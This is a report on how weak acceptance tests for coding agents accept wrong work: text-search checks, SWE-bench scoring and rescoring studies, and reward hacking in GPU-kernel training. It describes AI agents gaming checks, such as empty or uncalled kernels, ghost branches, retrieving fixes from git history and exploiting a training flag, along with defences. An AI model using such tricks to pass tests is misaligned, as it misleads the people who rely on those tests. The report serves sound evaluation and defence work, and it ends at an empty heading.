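# Weak acceptance tests for coding agents: how they are passed without the intended behaviour, and how to build and judge better ones

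## What an acceptance test for a coding agent is, and what a pass is meant to show

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by reading and editing files and running commands. Someone gives it a codebase and a description of what they want, such as a bug report, and it submits a patch, or diff, which is the set of code changes it proposes. Reading every patch to decide whether it does what was asked is slow, so people who run coding agents on many tasks usually rely on an acceptance test, which is any automatic check whose pass they take to mean that the task is done.

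Some acceptance tests are text checks, which search the code for words, names or patterns without running it. Others are behavioural tests, which run the code and compare what it does with what the test's author expected.

### From comparing text to running code

Until about 2021, researchers mostly measured how well models write code by comparing the text of the output with a reference solution. They looked for an exact match or used a fuzzy score such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts overlapping runs of words. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that this measures the wrong thing. One of their example problems asks for a function that returns a list with every element incremented by 1, and their model answered with `[i + 1 for i in l]`. Changing the plus to a minus barely alters the text but makes the function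 wrong. If the function is instead written as a four-line loop, it still works, but most of the overlap disappears. Any task has a huge number of correct programs, and a text comparison favours those that look like the reference.

They also tested this by computing BLEU scores for their largest model's answers, separately for those that worked and those that didn't. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Comparison with a human-written reference is also unreliable for bug fixes. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed textually from the developer's fix, and some of those changed a different part of the code.

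Chen and colleagues proposed HumanEval as a replacement, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test is a small program that calls the function on a chosen input and checks the output. An answer counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. Work on translating code between programming languages had already scored models this way. Chen and colleagues were most convinced by the argument that developers also judge code by running tests.

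Running code against tests did not reliably show whether it was correct. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found that adding tests to the same problems lowered almost every model's pass rate. Text checks also remained in use.

### One task, from bug report to score

HumanEval problems are self-contained and take a few lines to solve. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed *SWE-bench* to be closer to a programmer's daily work, and its format is still the usual one. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human experts screened, uses this format, and so does the harder SWE-bench Pro.

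The tasks come from GitHub, where a user files an issue (typically a bug report) and a developer answers with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers may merge into the main code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. For each one, they used the changes to test files as the task's tests and the remaining changes as the reference patch, which is the human solution. They then ran the tests with and without the reference patch and kept the 2,294 tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing.

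The same before-and-after run sorts the tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so they are the evidence that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and are meant to catch a patch that breaks something else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. So on a typical task, a patch that changes nothing relevant would pass 51 of the 52 tests, and only the remaining test is evidence that the agent fixed the bug.

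Take the task sphinx-doc__sphinx-8713. Sphinx is a tool that generates documentation from Python code, and a user had reported that the section "Other Parameters" came out in the wrong format when a setting called `napoleon_use_param` was on. The model gets the text of the report and the repository as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch. After that the harness takes over, which is the software that sets up the task, runs the submitted work and records the score:

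1. It resets the repository to the commit just before the human fix and installs the project.
2. It adds the task's tests.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch won't apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the score is zero.
4. It runs the tests and reads the status of each one from the log.
5. It records the task as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passed. A test that is missing from the log counts as a failure.

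The model in this example was SWE-Llama, an early system that Jimenez and colleagues trained themselves. It edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. On the user's own example, the patch would have looked like a fix. But one of the tests builds documentation with the setting off, and that test failed, so the harness correctly recorded the task as unresolved. If every test had left the setting on, the same patch would probably have passed.

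### What people infer from a pass

When a task is marked as resolved, people tend to conclude that the code now has the requested behaviour and that the agent was able to produce that behaviour, but either conclusion can be false while the other is true.

Under a weaker set of tests, the Sphinx patch would pass without producing the intended behaviour. An agent can also produce the intended behaviour without having the ability that the test is meant to show. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of a task, django__django-11099, and asked for the solution. The model wrote out the actual fix, a small change to the pattern that decides which usernames are valid. A patch copied from memory in this way would work, but it would be poor evidence that the model can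 track down a bug it has never met.

For the behaviour alone, the possible outcomes fit in a small table:

| | Test accepts the patch | Test refuses the patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch has the intended behaviour** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Patch lacks the intended behaviour** | False pass | Correct refusal |

False rejections are easy to overlook because a failed task looks like a failure of the agent. In another task that OpenAI describes, pylint-dev__pylint-4551, users wanted a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The human developer happened to name a helper function `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which appears nowhere in the task description. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function gets an import error before any test can run. The task got past a filter that Jimenez and colleagues meant to remove such tasks, and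 past the three experts who independently reviewed each task for SWE-bench Verified.

The Gemini case is not an error in the table. It belongs in the top left cell because the code would work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) has a broader term that covers it, "unearned pass", which means any pass that does not reflect the capability the task was supposed to measure, whether because the work is wrong or because the agent got the answer some other way. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) instead treats a retrieved fix as a kind of false positive, even if the code is fine. Here "false pass" keeps its narrow meaning of code that is accepted but lacks the intended behaviour.

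False rejections can make the problem of known answers worse by giving an advantage to models that have already seen the solution. In django__django-14725, the tests depend on a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description never explicitly requires. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django. A capable agent without that memory would most likely have failed.

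What a pass shows also depends on the agent's access to the tests. A visible test is one that the agent can see or run while working. A held-out test is unavailable to the agent until the harness scores the work. In SWE-bench, the tests from the pull request are held out, but the agent can run the repository's existing tests. Wu and colleagues require that the results of held-out tests stay hidden, as well as the text, until the choice of patch is final. If somebody runs the hidden tests, tells the agent that two failed and lets it try again, those tests have helped shape the patch even though the agent never read them, so passing them means less. Tests that the agent writes for itself can be useful while it works, but if it misread the bug report, they may well contain the same misreading.

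### Three ways to pass without the capability

An agent can get a pass it hasn't earned in roughly three ways.

- **The check requires too little.** The patch meets every condition in the test, and the conditions fall short of the task. No trickery is necessary. An honest but incomplete fix gets through the same gap as one that an agent tailored to the test.
- **The agent interferes with the harness.** It edits the tests, say, or the script that runs them. Something similar can even happen by accident. Wu and colleagues recount that in an early benchmark for automatic repair of PHP, the PHP interpreter under repair took part in judging its own tests.
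- **The agent retrieves a known answer.** It may remember the fix from training or find it on the web. It may also find it in the repository's git history, the record of all past changes, if whoever built the task forgot to remove the commits that came after the bug. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of runs on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved the fix and not derived it.

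This report is about checks that require too little. Interference and retrieval need different repairs, mostly limits on what the agent can reach, such as locking the test files, pruning the history and cutting off the network. Those repairs don't improve a test that accepts wrong code. But interference and retrieval can't be ignored, because in all three cases the log shows that every test passed.

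*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how a model that the AI company Poolside was training gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much bigger models. The team grew suspicious because the jump was sudden and didn't appear on other benchmarks. It turned out that the agent could find the reference solution in the git history. It seems quite possible that nobody would have looked if the gain had been smaller.

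A pass also does not show what the agent intended. Luo and colleagues label a pass as a deliberate violation only if the record of the run shows a concrete trick, a knowing choice to use it, and a connection between the trick and the grade. An unearned pass that lacks any of these is still unearned, but they do not label it deliberate. That seems the right default, because weak tests often accept ordinary mistakes.

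### What a false pass costs

People use acceptance tests to score agents on benchmarks, decide whether to merge code, and set rewards in training, and a false pass does different harm in each case.

In a benchmark, an undeserved pass makes a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI, for one, uses benchmark results in decisions about safety and deployment, so the error can matter beyond the leaderboard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) records how quickly confidence in two of the best-known benchmarks fell. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but in July it withdrew that recommendation. The audit behind the withdrawal, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Some had tests strict enough to reject correct work and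 others had tests loose enough to accept incomplete fixes, so shifting all the scores in one direction wouldn't correct them.

When a team uses tests to decide what to merge, a false pass affects whoever maintains the code. If a person still reviews each patch, it wastes that person's time. If nobody does, the fault goes into the product. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review agent-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting about a third of the human patches their projects had merged. This is not the false pass rate, because some objections were about style and project conventions, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

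A wrong test result does longer-lasting damage in training than in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning trains a model by making its rewarded outputs more likely, and for coding agents the reward is often just whether the tests passed. *The Verification Horizon* explains that a false pass in this setting reinforces incorrect behaviour, and a false rejection penalises correct behaviour. A false pass in a benchmark doesn't change the model, but in training it makes the model a little more likely to write the same kind of patch, and the next round of training starts from that changed model. In training, gaming a test, meaning passing it without delivering the intended behaviour, is also called reward hacking.

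## Checks that look for words or names in the code

A text check doesn't run the code, so it takes milliseconds, needs no database, test account or special hardware, and is often the first check people write. It can also cover a requirement that comparing outputs misses, such as a rule about how the code should reach its answer. But a program can contain a name without doing what the name suggests.

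### A limit on login attempts

Suppose a team wants to give a coding agent a ticket to limit login attempts in a web application to five per minute for each account. The login function currently checks the password and returns the result, however often someone calls it. The team needs an automatic way to tell whether the work is done.

The team might start by searching the patch for `rate_limit`, and an agent could pass by adding a comment that contains the word. A parser gets around this particular trick. It turns source code into a syntax tree, a structured record of the definitions, calls and conditions in a program, and Python's own parser leaves comments out. Using the tree, the team can require that a class called `RateLimit` exists, then that the login function calls it, then that the function does something with the result. Each requirement closes one shortcut and leaves another open:

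| What the check requires | Smallest change that passes | Why logins stay unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| The patch contains `rate_limit` | `# TODO: rate_limit` | Python ignores comments |
| A class named `RateLimit` exists | `class RateLimit: pass` | Nothing uses the class |
| The login function calls it | The line `RateLimit()` in the login function | The function creates an object and throws it away |
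| The login function uses the result | `if not RateLimit(): return "Too many attempts"` | The condition is never true |

The class is still empty after four rounds of tightening the check. The last row works because Python treats an ordinary object as true, so `not RateLimit()` is always false.

The team could go on and require the numbers 5 and 60, or a loop, or a dictionary of counts. At some point it becomes easier to write the feature than to fake it, and deliberate shortcuts probably get rarer. Honest mistakes still get through, though:

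```python
def login(user, password):
    limiter = RateLimit(attempts=5, seconds=60)
    if not limiter.allow(user):
        return too_many_attempts()
    return check_password(user, password)
```

Suppose that `RateLimit` now counts properly and keeps its counts inside the object. This function creates a new limiter on every call, so each count starts from zero and nobody ever reaches the limit. Moving the line that creates the limiter out of the function would fix this. A search for names gives the same result before and after the fix, but a test that makes six attempts within a minute would reveal the bug.

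The same checks also reject good work. A check for a class called `RateLimit` would fail an agent that set the limit in the web server's configuration, or that switched on a component the project already has under the name `Throttle`, even though either could be the better solution.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that, trivial cases aside, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has a given behaviour. A check on the text can still avoid false passes by rejecting everything it can't verify, but then it also rejects some correct programs. Teams that train models to write code for graphics processors (GPUs) have moved towards such strict checks in response to one loophole after another.

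### Rewarding code for being in Triton

These teams want models that write kernels. A kernel is a small program that a GPU runs many times in parallel, and machine-learning systems spend much of their time in kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, comes with well-tuned kernels. Triton is a Python-like language for writing new ones. In a typical task, the model gets a piece of PyTorch code and has to write Triton code that computes the same thing, preferably faster.

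Comparing outputs can't show whether the model rewrote the PyTorch code as a Triton kernel, because the outputs also match if it returns the code unchanged. The team therefore needs a second check on how the code gets its result. An obvious option is to search the text of the code for `@triton.jit`, which programmers write on the line above a function to mark it as a Triton kernel.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTriton*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. They first had it imitate worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an output that passed the tests and also passed a rule-based check that it was Triton code. Everything else earned 0. To see what the rule contributed, they trained another model with the tests alone and counted the outputs that lacked the marker. They did this on two benchmarks, TritonBench-T and level 1 of KernelBench,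 which consists of single operations:

| Model | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench level 1 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4 | 4 |
| Trained with tests only | 18 | 25 |
| Trained with tests and the Triton rule | 5 | 6 |

The model drifted towards plain PyTorch when it only had to pass the tests, but stayed about where it had been before reinforcement learning when the rule was added. So the rule had some effect, but the counts can't show whether the kernels were useful, because a marker above a useless kernel is counted and also satisfies the rule.

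Li and colleagues also found such kernels when they read the code. One task combined a convolution, which takes a lot of computation, with a ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero. The model often wrote a valid Triton kernel for the ReLU and left the convolution to PyTorch. In other outputs it wrote a kernel that nothing calls, like the empty `RateLimit` class. Li and colleagues describe low-quality kernels as highly prevalent in all the models they evaluated. When they used reinforcement learning without the worked examples first, the reward still rose, but most of the outputs contained a kernel that nothing calls.

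In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change when the test checks what the kernels do. They gave each model ten attempts per task and counted the task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Without such a check, AutoTriton solved 87% of level 1 and 94% of level 2, which has 100 short sequences of operations. They then added a rule that looks for actual calls to the kernel and flags reliance on PyTorch, and a second language model that judged whether the kernel did the job. With both added, AutoTriton's results fell to 57% on level 1 and 1% on level 2. In one of their examples of invalid code, the Triton kernel only copies data, while PyTorch's `torch.matmul` does the matrix multiplication.

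AutoTriton's training may not have caused all of its drop from 94% to 1%, since DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model without this training, fell from 79% to 14% on the same tasks. The model judge may also have wrongly accepted or rejected some code. One version of TritonRL, which was trained with the stricter check, still fell from 77% to 23% on level 2 when that check was applied, though it barely changed on level 1, from 81% to 78%. Its reinforcement learning had used only level 1 tasks, so it may not have had much chance to learn to pass the stricter check on the longer level 2 tasks.

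### Recording which kernels run

A log of what a program executes is harder to fake than a name in its source. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) modifies the part of Triton that launches kernels so that it logs each kernel it launches. If no Triton kernel runs, the generated code counts as incorrect, whatever markers it contains.

They run this check in two modes because they had seen a generated program exploit a PyTorch flag that marks whether a model is in training and is on by default. The program contained a kernel that nothing called, and it skipped the real computation whenever the flag was on, which made it look very fast in the benchmark.

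By this standard, about 10% of the released AutoTriton model's outputs on level 1 gamed the test. Woo and colleagues found that only 65% of its single attempts on level 1 were valid. The two figures are compatible because the second standard is stricter. Liu and colleagues require only that some Triton kernel runs, while Woo and colleagues also object if PyTorch does the main work. Liu and colleagues' own 14-billion-parameter model gamed the test on 1.7% of level 1 cases. On level 2, its rate fell from about 20% to about 3% during training.

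A less blatant shortcut remained, which Liu and colleagues call "lazy optimization". In their example, the model wrote a real kernel, called it and used its result, but the kernel only did a simple summation and PyTorch did everything else. The kernel took up 0.014% of the GPU time, so even an infinitely fast version would have made no noticeable difference.

The usual speed score didn't expose this. It counts outputs that are correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, and a program that is almost entirely PyTorch runs at about the same speed. AutoTriton scored 30.6% on level 2 by this measure, but only 9.2% when Liu and colleagues required a speed-up of at least 1.2 times. As they trained their own model, the usual score kept improving while the stricter one levelled off after about 100 steps.

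Their next repair was to reward the model for working on the slow parts. For each correct output, the reward became

reward = 1 + speed-up + share,

where the speed-up is the reference's running time divided by the new code's, capped at 3, and the share is the fraction of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. An incorrect output still got nothing. They also filtered the training examples by share, dropping everything below 30%, keeping everything above 40%, and keeping a rising fraction in between. Together, these changes substantially raised the proportion of kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast. Making the training more stable hadn't done so on its own.

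Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't gain from inflating its share with slow kernels, because the speed-up term dominates. This seems only partly right, because a slow kernel can get a program past the filter without lowering its reward. Take a program that leaves all the useful work to PyTorch and adds a trivial kernel. If the kernel takes almost no time, the speed-up is 1 and the share is 0. If the kernel takes as long as everything else, the speed-up is 0.5 and the share is 0.5. The reward is 2 in both cases, but the filter keeps the slow version and drops the fast one. This can happen because the share measures where the time is spent, which isn't quite the same as where the useful work is done. Liu and colleagues don't report that their model did this, and the improvement in real speed suggests that it wasn't common.

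Even their example of a good result uses PyTorch for the convolution, although the model's own kernels account for 86.15% of the GPU time. During training, the model had tried to write convolutions in Triton but couldn't match cuDNN, Nvidia's highly optimised library.

Whether using cuDNN for the convolution is gaming depends on what the person wanted. It is a sensible choice if they wanted a faster program, but not if they wanted to find out whether the model can write a convolution in Triton. Much of the disagreement between these papers about what counts as valid comes from mixing these two tasks.

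### Banning words

Another approach is to list what the code may not contain. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level language, and gave zero reward to outputs with certain words in them. Each word came from a trick they had observed:

- `torch.nn`, because the model copied the PyTorch code and collected the reward for a correct answer at normal speed.
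- `try` and `except`, because the model wrapped a broken kernel in Python's error handling and fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed.
- `pass`, Python's word for an empty block, because the model defined a class that inherited everything from the reference solution and added nothing.

They also gave zero to any use of PyTorch's functional operators, after the model kept fusing the easy steps and leaving the convolutions alone.

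All of these words have legitimate uses. Programmers use `try` and `except` to handle errors and `pass` for blocks that are empty on purpose. `torch.nn` contains `torch.nn.Parameter`, which holds a model's weights. Baronio and colleagues explicitly allowed this class in the prompt they gave their model, and their showcase kernel uses it. The rule they enforced must therefore have been narrower than a search for `torch.nn`, which would have given that kernel a score of zero.

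A check that searches for a banned word's letters anywhere in the code can flag harmless text. It would find `try` in `geometry` and `pass` in the comment "Forward pass of the model", which appears in the PyTorch code of one of the tasks. Matching whole words avoids the first error but not the second, while checking the syntax tree avoids both. A check can also miss code it should catch. For example, banning only `torch.nn` would miss `torch.relu` and `torch.conv2d`, which do the same jobs under other names.

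Rejecting any kernel that contains `try` may be acceptable in training, because the model can usually write the same kernel without it and loses little on this task if it learns never to use it. The rule would make little sense for deciding which patches to merge into an ordinary project, where reviewers often want careful error handling.

Some training systems outside GPU code also use text comparison to set rewards. SWE-RL, which Baronio and colleagues cite, trains models on ordinary software changes and rewards them for how closely their edit resembles the human one. This reward has the same weakness as the BLEU scores that Chen and colleagues tested. The faulty Sphinx patch might well earn much of the reward because it edited the right function, while a correct fix in a different file would earn very little.

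### Following the calls

A syntax tree can support much stricter rules than a list of words. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe six kinds of gaming that they met while training GPT-5 to write Triton:

- A "baseline kernel" isn't a new kernel at all. The code just calls PyTorch's version.
- An "identity kernel" copies PyTorch's finished result without changing it.
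- A "no-op kernel" does arithmetic that changes nothing, such as adding zeros or multiplying by ones.
- With an "unused output", the kernel computes something and the program ignores it.
- A "ghost optimization" puts the kernel behind a condition that always sends the program to PyTorch.
- A "forgotten kernel" is one that nothing calls.

They call their first defence static reachability analysis. The checker parses the code and lists the kernels. It starts at the class where execution begins, collects every name mentioned there, looks up the functions and classes those names refer to, and collects the names in those too. It repeats this until it finds no new names. The code passes if the collection includes at least one kernel's name.

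This analysis catches the forgotten kernel, but finding a kernel's name in the code doesn't show that the program ever reaches it. In a ghost optimization, the kernel's name is in a branch that never runs, and the analysis still collects it. Code also passes if it has one reachable kernel, however little that kernel does. Tehrani and colleagues know that the analysis has gaps, and they send code that passes to a model judge, again GPT-5, with a description of the known tricks and a label for new ones.

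Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Huawei (2026) go further without running the code. In *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, they train models to write Triton for the company's Ascend processors. Their checker rejects submissions that have no kernel or only empty ones, and it follows calls through helper functions to confirm that the main function invokes a kernel. It also rejects placeholder kernels, which load data and store it again unchanged.

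The most important rule in Zhou and colleagues' checker uses a list of allowed functions instead of banned ones. Apart from its kernels, the main function may call only a few approved PyTorch functions, for jobs such as allocating memory and reshaping data. The checker rejects any other call, so it doesn't need to recognise every way of handing the computation to PyTorch.

Applied to the six published examples, the checks in these papers should give the following results:

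| Kind of gaming | Marker is present | Kernel's name is reachable | Some kernel runs | Only approved calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Forgotten kernel | accepts | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Ghost optimization | accepts | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| Identity kernel | accepts | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| No-op kernel | accepts | accepts | accepts | refuses |
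| Unused output | accepts | accepts | accepts | refuses |

The approved list does well because all six tricks need PyTorch to do the real computation somewhere. It still has loopholes, and Zhou and colleagues block several of them separately. For example, a program can build the name of a PyTorch function while it runs, so the name never appears in the source. It can also compute difficult values on the CPU beforehand and pass them to the kernel as a table.

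The list also rules out the sensible program that uses a library for its convolution. That is reasonable if the aim is complete Triton implementations, but it doesn't by itself produce fast ones. The model that Zhou and colleagues trained wrote correct kernels for 35 of the 100 tasks on level 2 of KernelBench, and only 7 of those kernels ran at least as fast as PyTorch.

### When searching the text is enough

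Some requirements are about the text itself. If a project requires every source file to begin with a particular licence notice, a file that does so meets the requirement, and there is no further behaviour to test. The same goes for a rule that files must not contain tabs. The check for a licence notice should still match its exact wording and position, since a search for the word "licence" would also accept a comment about a driving licence.

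Forbidden calls are a slightly harder case. A team may decide that its application must never call `eval`, which runs arbitrary text as code, or a function that the next version of a library will remove. Searching the syntax tree for these calls finds nearly all ordinary uses, including those in branches that a test might never run. It gives less protection against an agent that benefits from hiding the call, because the agent can build the function's name at run time. For a serious security rule, it would be safer to make the call impossible in the environment where the code runs.

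A text check can also save time as a first filter. Zhou and colleagues analyse the source, compile it, compare its outputs with the reference and measure its speed, in that order, and stop at the first failure, so bad submissions never take up time on the expensive hardware. Passing the source analysis earns only 0.02 of a maximum reward of 1.30, so a model gains little by passing that stage alone.

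Putting a filter before other tests can't create new false passes, because a submission still has to pass those tests. But it can create false rejections, which later tests can't undo. The filter should therefore reject only patches that can't be correct. For the login ticket, it could safely reject a patch that changes only comments. If it rejected every patch without a class named `RateLimit`, it would reject the fix in the web server's configuration before testing whether that fix worked.

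## Tests that run the code and still accept wrong work

Running the code exposes the empty `RateLimit` class from the login example, because a class that does nothing can't block a sixth attempt. But a test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs and checks a limited number of results, so it accepts every program that gets those results right. Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the only test is `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`. All of these pass:

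```python
def median(xs): return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
def median(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)
def median(xs): return 2
```

The version that sorts gives the wrong answer for most lists of even length, the one that sums calculates the mean, and the last one ignores the list. Adding `assert median([1, 2, 3, 10]) == 2.5` makes all three fail. The two tests still accept a function that returns the correct median but reorders the caller's list, and more inputs won't reveal that as long as the tests check only the returned value. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, doesn't help much, since the original test already executes every line of all three functions.

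*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* addressed HumanEval's shortage of test inputs. Its tool, EvalPlus, gets new inputs from a language model and makes more by changing them slightly, such as by repeating an item in a list. According to Wu and colleagues, it filters out inputs that break the problem's preconditions and takes the expected outputs from a reference solution. This gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the extra tests lowered pass rates by 15–20% on HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. The method works well for small, self-contained functions. In a large project, someone must first work out where a new test belongs and what it needs to run, such as a database, and the bug report may not specify the right output.

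### Where the gaps are

Li and colleagues altered the reference patches in SWE-bench Verified to find out what its tests miss, then examined a sample of 77 tasks on which at least one altered patch still passed. The tests tried too few inputs on 43 tasks, covered only some of the paths that the fix changes on 15, and had assertions that were too loose on 13. The other 6 tasks depended on something in the program's environment that the tests left out.

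Trying too few inputs often means testing the example in the bug report and little else. One SWE-bench task asks for a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn to cope with missing values in `x` and `y`. The developers' test blanks out the same rows in both columns. IBM's SWE-1.0 agent passed it with code that, slightly simplified, reads:

```python
x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
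if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("different lengths")
```

`dropna` removes missing values. If a row is missing only its `x` value, the two columns end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error. The reference patch instead drops every row where either value is missing.

Tests can also cover one route through the code when the fix has to change several. In the mathematics library SymPy, anyone who made their own variant of the `Permutation` class found that the library kept handing back plain `Permutation` objects. An agent called Bloop fixed the usual way of creating an object and missed some of the internal ones. In outline:

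```python
p = MyPermutation([1, 0, 2])
assert isinstance(p, MyPermutation)      # tested
assert isinstance(p * p, MyPermutation)  # not tested
```

One Django task changes the output format of `escape()`. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to undo that format, so it has to change too. An agent called Trae updated only `escape()` and passed, because the developers' test never called `urlize()`.

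An assertion is too loose if right and wrong results both satisfy it. Another Django fix makes a loop over a `Paginator` produce `Page` objects, where a careless fix might produce plain lists. The test amounts to this:

```python
for page, items in zip(paginator, expected):
    assert list(page) == items
```

Calling `list` on a `Page` gives the same result as calling it on a plain list, so the test can't detect the difference the fix is about.

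The remaining gap concerns behaviour that the task never mentions because it should stay as it is. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example from SymPy. With a setting called `evaluate` turned off, the library refused to create ordinary points and complained about imaginary coordinates that weren't there. An agent called CodeStory made the whole check depend on that setting. In outline:

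```python
if evaluate and has_imaginary_part(coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary coordinates")
```

With `evaluate` off, the library no longer raises the error by mistake, but it now accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues also cite an older study of automatic repair tools, in which most of the passing patches amounted to deleting the functionality in question.

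SWE-bench widens this gap unnecessarily by running only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues took 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran all of the developers' existing tests on them. After excluding tests of coding style, they found that 68 of the patches (8%) broke something that the reference patch leaves intact. The agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

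### Rescoring old submissions

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ran additional tests on patches that had already passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. GPT-4o wrote the new tests from the issue, the code and the existing tests. When a submitted patch and the reference patch got different results on these tests, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

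They found inadequate tests on 36 tasks, 23 of them in Lite and 26 in Verified, with some in both. Agents had submitted 599 passing patches for the affected tasks in Lite and 584 for those in Verified. The new tests rejected 170 (28%) of the Lite patches and 92 (16%) of the Verified patches. These rates cover only tasks with known weaknesses and would be much lower for the whole benchmark.

The 345 wrongly accepted patches in the UTBoost study also include some that passed because the harness misread test results. SWE-bench uses a parser to extract test names and results from the log, and this parser misread entries that ran over more than one line. For one Django test, it recorded part of the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name. Yu and colleagues repaired the parser, and the repair alone turned 64 passes in Lite and 79 in Verified into failures. Many of those patches also failed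 the study's new tests. With each patch counted once, the totals are 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. The new tests caught 262 of the 345, and only the repair exposed the other 83, where stronger tests would not have helped if the harness misread their results.

After both corrections, 18 of 44 agents changed rank on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on Verified. The top two on Verified, Amazon Q Developer and devlo, fell from 55% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

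Wang and colleagues took a more direct approach with a tool called PatchDiff. It shows a language model an agent's patch beside the reference patch and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. They ran each test 20 times with both patches to discard those with inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (30%), and 215 of those had passed all the developers' own tests. Discarding all 260 would leave the three agents in the same order but narrow the gap between the second and the third from 7.2 points to 2.2.

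The 260 patches shouldn't all be discarded, though. The researchers examined 77 of them and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. From the 22, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about 6 points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of those were wrong, the same arithmetic would give about 31%.

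*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as UTBoost, is the largest rescoring of SWE-bench Verified so far. It retested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. GPT-5 wrote new tests from the issue and the reference patch, then tests for related lines that no test had executed, and finally tests to catch deliberately faulty versions of the reference patch. The resulting suite rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%) across 251 of the 500 tasks.

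The average score fell by 14.6 points. Asking for more tests accounted for 10.3 of those points, reaching unexecuted lines added only 1, and the faulty versions added about 3. All 30 agents changed rank, some of them by a lot:

| Agent | Original score | New score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
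| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 → 8 |
| TRAE, June 2025 version | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7 → 18 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8 → 2 |

The original scores of all 30 agents lay within 8.4 points of each other, so the reshuffling is less dramatic than it looks. The SWE-ABS study also rescored 29 models that worked only through a command line. Their original scores ranged from 8% to 74%, and none moved more than three places. Weak tests therefore seem to distort scores and the order of models with similar scores, but they don't make a poor model look like a good one.

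Harder tasks can have weak tests too. The best agent solved only 46% of the full SWE-bench Pro benchmark, and the same method lowered scores on 150 of its tasks by 16.5 points on average.

How many patches fail depends heavily on who wrote the new tests. In the SWE-ABS study, Yu and colleagues also ran the UTBoost tests on their 11,041 patches, and those tests rejected only 105. Li and colleagues, who wrote tests to catch their altered versions, report that the scores of the top ten agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. A patch that passes all these tests may still be wrong. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that counting every unrefuted patch as correct gives the highest score consistent with the evidence, and that further valid refutations can only lower it. Not every refutation is valid, because a new test can also be wrong.

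### When a different result is not a wrong one

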